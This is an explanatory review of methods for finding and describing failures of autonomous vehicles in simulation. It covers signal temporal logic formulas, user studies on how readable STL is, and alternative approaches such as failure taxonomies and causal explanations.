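The first formula had a perfect failure rate, but it mostly describes a pedestrian who does nothing unusual. It fixes the pedestrian's acceleration at almost zero, so the pedestrian keeps walking at the same speed and the car hits them. If the 4 meters is the distance to the middle of the car's lane, as in Koren and colleagues' set-up, the pedestrian gets there after 2.67 seconds. At a constant speed, the car reaches the crosswalk after 2.99 seconds, when the pedestrian is only half a meter past the middle of the lane and still in front of the car.

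Koren and colleagues had already found nearly the same crash. In one of their set-ups, the pedestrian also started 4 meters from the middle of the lane, and both of their search methods quickly found a collision in which the pedestrian hardly deviated from a steady walk. They blamed the car, which ignored pedestrians until they stepped into the road. They could explain the crash this way because they knew the driving rules, but the 2020 formula doesn't contain that explanation.

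Late detection may not fully explain the failure. If the lane has a typical width of 3.7 meters, the pedestrian steps off the curb after about 1.4 seconds, when the car is still 18 meters away. To stop in that distance, the car would have to brake steadily at about 3.8 m/s². That is nearly twice the comfortable rate in the left-turn tests, but real brakes can achieve it on a dry road. The formula doesn't show whether the car noticed the pedestrian too late, misjudged the pedestrian's position or failed to brake hard enough, and each problem would need a different repair.

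The baseline, importance sampling, was also a poor match for this failure. It helps when a crash requires something rare, but this crash happens when the pedestrian behaves normally. Making unusual accelerations more common tends to move the pedestrian out of the car's path. Ordinary random sampling would be a better comparison, because it would leave most pedestrians walking at nearly their original speed and might produce crashes almost as often as the formula does.

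### A family of failures or a single one?

The crosswalk formula requires the acceleration to equal a particular value. Because acceleration is continuous, the probability that it takes any exact value is zero. Under the original model, a trajectory therefore satisfies such a formula with probability zero, even if similar trajectories are common. The left-turn test avoids this problem because it has only seven possible disturbances, so an equality such as "the disturbance equals a major speedup" will sometimes hold.

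Fixing the acceleration throughout the run also fixes the pedestrian's path. Only the remaining disturbances can vary, so the sampled runs amount to one crash repeated with different sensor errors. A 100% failure rate is much easier to achieve for one path than for a range of paths.

A formula with a range would be more useful. Suppose the car is 2 meters wide and doesn't brake, and the pedestrian is a point. A constant acceleration $a$ along the pedestrian's path shifts their position by $\tfrac{1}{2}a(2.99)^2 \approx 4.5a$ meters by the time the car arrives. The car then hits the pedestrian for any acceleration between about −0.33 and +0.11 m/s². From that range, an engineer could see how much the pedestrian's behavior could vary without preventing the crash, and could use the probability model to estimate how often pedestrians stay within it.

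Widening the range around zero lowers the average likelihood, which biases the search toward the exact value. A grammar that allowed only inequalities would help, although the search could still return a very narrow interval. Setting a minimum width, or rewarding the total probability that a formula covers, would address the problem more directly.

The results also have a column headed "log-likelihood" that appears to contain likelihoods. This matters because a difference of 2 between log-likelihoods means that one likelihood is about 7.4 times the other. The disturbances are continuous, so these likelihoods are probability densities, which depend on the units of measurement. Readers therefore can't compare them with the left-turn figures.

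### How fair was the comparison?

Corso and Kochenderfer used a search to find the formulas before measuring their failure rates. The baseline's distribution was fixed in advance and wasn't adjusted using earlier crashes. The failure rates therefore show how often each method produces crashes once it is ready to use, but they don't account for the effort of finding the formulas.

With ten runs per formula, the search would take 300,000 runs. In the sudden-acceleration case, the baseline would find about 2,400 collisions in that many runs, given its failure rate of 0.8%. After the search, the formula would need another 2,500 runs to find as many, not counting any crashes found during the search. So a tester who only wants many crashes may do just as well with the baseline, though its crashes would be far less likely ones. The search is easier to justify if the tester wants an explanation or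 plans to use the formula many times.

A uniform distribution is also a weak form of importance sampling. About 2% of uniform runs (1 in 49) include major speedups at two particular steps, yet only 0.8% of the baseline's runs crashed. If the baseline was uniform, most runs with those two speedups must have ended safely, presumably because the many other disturbances changed the outcome. The formula avoids this by leaving the other steps to the original model, where disturbances are rare.

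Stronger methods were available. In their companion paper, Corso and colleagues also compared their work with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly adjusts the sampling distribution to resemble the most dangerous runs found so far. Their own method estimates $v(s)$, the probability of an eventual failure from each state $s$ of the simulation. It then picks a disturbance $x$, leading to the next state $s'$, with probability

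$$
\pi(x \mid s) = \frac{p(x \mid s)\,v(s')}{v(s)} .
$$

If the estimates of $v$ are exact, every run ends in failure, and each failure appears in proportion to its true probability. This approach covers all the failure modes that the model allows, whereas a formula may cover only one. However, it needs access to the simulator's state, becomes difficult with many vehicles, and doesn't describe the crashes it produces.

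In these experiments, Corso and Kochenderfer did not run the most obvious comparison, adaptive stress testing, which would have shown whether the formulas' crashes were close to the most likely ones possible. They also judged for themselves whether the formulas were easy to understand.

For future work, Corso and Kochenderfer propose measuring how much of the space of failures the formulas cover, improving the optimization, and using more complex simulators. Corso's 2021 thesis, *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, improved efficiency in other ways, such as reusing knowledge from earlier tests when testing a new version of a system. Its driving tests still used a rule-based car at a crosswalk and a T-intersection.

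*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) later applied adaptive stress testing and a newer sampling method to the software of a commercial self-driving truck for the first time, in a simulated scenario where another vehicle merges into the truck's lane. Both methods found rare failures where ordinary random sampling found none. The team summarized these failures using principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the main patterns of variation in data, instead of searching for logical formulas.

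## Can engineers understand the formulas, and how else can failures be described?

Corso and Kochenderfer chose signal temporal logic partly because it "has a natural-language description that is easily understood." They judge their method by three measures, failure rate, likelihood and interpretability, but they don't quantify interpretability. As evidence of it, they read each formula and explain the crash in prose.

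The sudden-acceleration formula is the best case for their claim:

$$
\square_{[0,\,0.36]}\; a_{\text{maj}} .
$$

The formula requires the other car to make a major speedup at every time step from 0 to 0.36 seconds. Though very short, it can be read in two ways. By the paper's definition, the interval includes both ends, so the formula requires three speedups, at 0, 0.18 and 0.36 seconds. But Corso and Kochenderfer's prose describes two, and the likelihood they report also fits two. An engineer who tried to reproduce the crash from the formula alone could easily add one speedup too many.

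The second crosswalk formula is harder to interpret. For the whole run, it fixes the pedestrian's acceleration at −0.32 m/s² along the road and −0.27 m/s² across it. It also fixes the error in the car's measurement of the pedestrian's crossing speed at 0.26 m/s. Corso and Kochenderfer say this error makes the car misjudge where the pedestrian is. That is plausible because an error of 0.26 m/s shifts the pedestrian's predicted position two seconds ahead by about half a meter.

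But the error may have nothing to do with the crash. The search rewards keeping a disturbance near its most probable value, even when the disturbance is irrelevant. Here that value is zero, and 0.26 is close to it for an error with a standard deviation of 1 m/s. Over the 3.2-second run, this condition alone makes the average likelihood more than 100 times as high.

### What happened when people read STL

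Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested how well people can use STL to check a plan. Their 62 participants studied a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which the blue team has to reach a flag and bring it home without running into a red player. Each participant saw 30 starting positions, each with an STL specification of what blue may do, and judged whether every plan that fits the specification would win, at least one would lose, or no plan fits it.

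Average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Picking among the three answers at random would give 33% on average, and answering "valid" every time would give 50%, because half of the specifications were valid.

The participants tended to approve specifications. They were right about most of the valid ones and wrong about most of those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In safety work, approving a bad specification is more dangerous than rejecting a good one, because the approved rule permits a failure.

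Thirteen participants rated themselves as familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Familiarity correlated only weakly with higher scores (a rank correlation of 0.28). These thirteen were very confident in their answers, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

Siu and colleagues presented the specifications as raw formulas, as indented English text, or as decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the English, but their accuracy didn't differ significantly between formats. The symbols may therefore be only a small part of the difficulty, and rule-based translation into English, which Lee and colleagues offered for their aircraft formulas, may not help much.

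The team also reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic was interpretable. Only three cited social-science research in support, and none tested the claim on people other than the authors. Siu told MIT News (2023) that researchers confuse having a precise meaning with being interpretable to humans.

Siu also worked on a follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), which tried to improve people's judgment by having them work with the material instead of just reading it, a method called active learning. The 55 participants judged specifications for a similar game, this time choosing between only two answers. Before answering, two of the three groups had to draw either three trajectories that obeyed the specification and won, or one that obeyed it and lost. One of these groups also got automatic feedback on whether its trajectories obeyed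 the specification.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, compared with 45% in the first experiment, but guessing accounts for part of the difference. If people either knew the answer or guessed evenly among the options, they knew about 18% of the answers in the first experiment and 30% in the second.

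Drawing examples may have misled some people. When a specification allowed a loss, the participants who missed it were more likely to have drawn trajectories that obeyed the rules than those who noticed it. They apparently understood the specification well enough to draw three legal wins, and took those wins as evidence that blue couldn't lose. One participant instead imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get tagged. Adaptive stress testing automates roughly this approach.

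### How far these results apply to the driving formulas

An engineer who reads a failure description faces the same kind of question: does every trajectory that satisfies this formula end in a crash? People are evidently bad at answering such questions in their heads, but an engineer with a simulator can estimate how often the crash happens. Corso and Kochenderfer estimated each failure rate from 500 runs, and a figure of 96.8% or 16.4% next to a formula makes it much harder for engineers to read into the formula what they hope to find.

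The driving formulas are also much shorter. The longest has about a dozen symbols, compared with 17 to 49 in the first experiment and 43 to 97 in the second. Brevity probably helps, though neither experiment found that complexity had a significant effect on accuracy, and neither used formulas as short as these. An earlier study that Siu and colleagues cite gives some indirect evidence that brevity helps. Students reading a formal language called Z recognized symbols correctly 89% of the time, but their accuracy fell to 63% on incomplete operations. Seeing what a short driving formula requires is closer to recognizing symbols.

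Examples could also help. Siu and colleagues recommend showing example runs beside a specification, and Hurley and colleagues suggest having a program find edge cases to show the reader. The 2020 method already produces example runs, and the exceptions may be the most informative. At a failure rate of 96.8% over 500 runs, the other car sped up without a collision in about 16. Comparing those runs with the crashes could show what else the outcome depends on.

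The engineer still has to work out why the car fails and what to change. Neither experiment measured how well people do this or used the driving formulas, and Corso and Kochenderfer didn't try the formulas on engineers. Researchers could test this directly by planting a known fault in the driving software, giving one group of engineers the formula and another group a few recorded crashes, and comparing how often each group finds the fault.

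### From one formula to a collection of failures

Corso's 2021 thesis, *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, identifies poor interpretability, scalability and efficiency as three weaknesses of existing black-box methods. It addresses poor interpretability by describing failures in STL.

Kochenderfer, Corso and colleagues also wrote the textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, which MIT Press scheduled for November 2026. The book groups explainability with reachability analysis (working out which states a system can reach) and runtime monitoring.

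In an interview for Stanford HAI's *The Evolution of Safety* (2025), Kochenderfer said that testers need a statistically significant collection of failures to identify and characterize the failure modes. The 2020 method searches for one formula at a time, without building such a collection first.

Zhang and colleagues start with the collection, sorting violations of an STL requirement into classes. They represent each class with *parametric* STL, in which a formula has blanks in place of some numbers, such as "the speed stays above ___ for ___ seconds." To classify a violation, their method looks for suitable values to fill the blanks. This keeps the precision of a formula while allowing for several kinds of failure, but it can't describe a kind that the earlier search missed.

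### When the important quantities have no names

Any STL formula, with or without blanks, must refer to measurable quantities. Siu and colleagues note that researchers who call a specification interpretable seem to mean mainly that its numbers have meanings. The driving tests meet that condition because their disturbances are things like acceleration and turn signals.

Failures of a system that works from camera images are harder to describe. A frame of 1280 × 720 video has 921,600 pixels, and a formula that set limits on the brightness of a few of them would be precise but useless to a reader. The internal numbers that a neural network computes from an image have the same problem. "Component 17 stays above 0.4" is a valid STL condition, but it may be that no one knows what component 17 measures.

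A tester could define a more meaningful quantity for the search to use, such as the distance to the nearest glass door. But that works only if the tester already suspects that glass doors cause trouble, and much of the appeal of black-box search is that it can find failures nobody suspected.

### Three other ways to describe a failure

Recent work offers alternatives. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) sorts recordings of failures into categories with English names. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) identifies which objects in a scene led to a crash. *ReasonSTL* (2026) keeps temporal logic but uses a language model to translate English into it.

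| Method | Takes in | Returns | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for an STL formula | A simulator, a probability model and a grammar | A formula whose failure rate the tester can measure | The formula includes an irrelevant condition or covers only one failure mode |
| Categories from recordings | Recordings of many failures | Named categories with descriptions and frequencies | The stated cause is plausible but wrong |
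| Causal explanation | One failing scene that the tester can change and rerun | A minimal set of objects that reproduces the crash, or whose removal prevents it | Other sets may explain the same crash equally well |
| Translation by a language model | An English description | An STL formula | The formula is valid but means something else |

Gupta and colleagues' method looks at the frames around each failure and selects those where the scene changes noticeably. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, then writes a likely cause for each recording. A language model groups those causes into categories, repeats the grouping with reworded instructions, and merges the results.

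They checked the explanations on recordings of robots failing at kitchen tasks, where experts had already written down the reasons for the failures. A language model judged that the explanation matched the experts' reason in 76% of 100 simulated cases, but in only 57% of 30 cases with a real robot. These figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, so newer models may do better.

For a robot navigating offices by camera, the method's categories of failure included thin protruding objects and featureless surfaces, and the individual causes included glass doors and blank walls. The team collected 40,000 extra training samples in places with such features and retrained the robot, which lowered its failure rate from 46% to 18%. Collecting the same number of samples evenly across the environment lowered it to 34%.

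That result is better evidence of usefulness than anything in the 2020 driving tests, because the descriptions helped to fix the system. It doesn't prove that the explanations are right, since a category can lead engineers to the right places even when its explanation is wrong. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their models can give plausible but incorrect explanations. A simulator can test an STL formula directly, but someone has to turn a phrase like "narrow gap misjudgments" into a test first.

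Yaacov and colleagues explain failures by changing the scene and running it again. In their main example, a simulated car crashes on a track with several obstacles. A *sufficient explanation* is a minimal set of obstacles that still produces the same crash when the others are removed. A *necessary explanation* is a minimal set whose removal prevents that crash.

In one scene, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to cause the crash, and so are obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone doesn't prevent the crash, because the other combination remains. Removing 1 and 3 together breaks both combinations and prevents it, even though those two couldn't have caused it by themselves. So an engineer who knows how to reproduce a failure may still not know how to avoid it.

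With 15 to 19 obstacles, finding a necessary explanation took between about 50 and 2,300 simulated runs per crash, depending on the track. That is far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of runs a formula search can need, but the result explains only one crash. The definition of sufficiency is also quite narrow, because it considers only the scene with every other obstacle removed. An extra obstacle might cause the car to steer away from the crash. A formula's failure rate is a broader test in this respect, because the disturbances the formula leaves free vary from run to run.

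The same idea would be useful for checking the driving formulas. In the sudden-acceleration case, the autonomous car completes its turn safely if nothing disturbs the other car, so removing the speedups prevents the crash. In the first crosswalk case, where the pedestrian hardly accelerates, setting the acceleration to exactly zero would probably not prevent the crash. An engineer could learn from a few extra simulations that the pedestrian's acceleration isn't the problem.

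Few engineers write STL fluently, and translation by language models solves this separate problem. *ReasonSTL* combines a language model with external tools and a training method that rewards intermediate steps. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses language models to draft the formulas, then generates dangerous driving scenarios from them. This reverses the 2020 method, which starts with a simulator and ends with a formula. The newer method is convenient for testing dangers that a person or a language model has already identified.

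An engineer who reviews a model's formula may miss a mistranslation, because the task is much like the one in Siu and colleagues' experiment, where people tended to approve what they saw. Asking the model to translate the formula back into English may not help if the model makes the same mistake twice.

Concrete runs are a better check, because a program can decide whether a run satisfies a formula. It could show the engineer one run that barely satisfies the formula and one that barely fails, and the engineer could judge whether the formula separates them correctly. For the sudden-acceleration formula, the program's result on a run with speedups at only the first two steps would show which of the two readings it uses.
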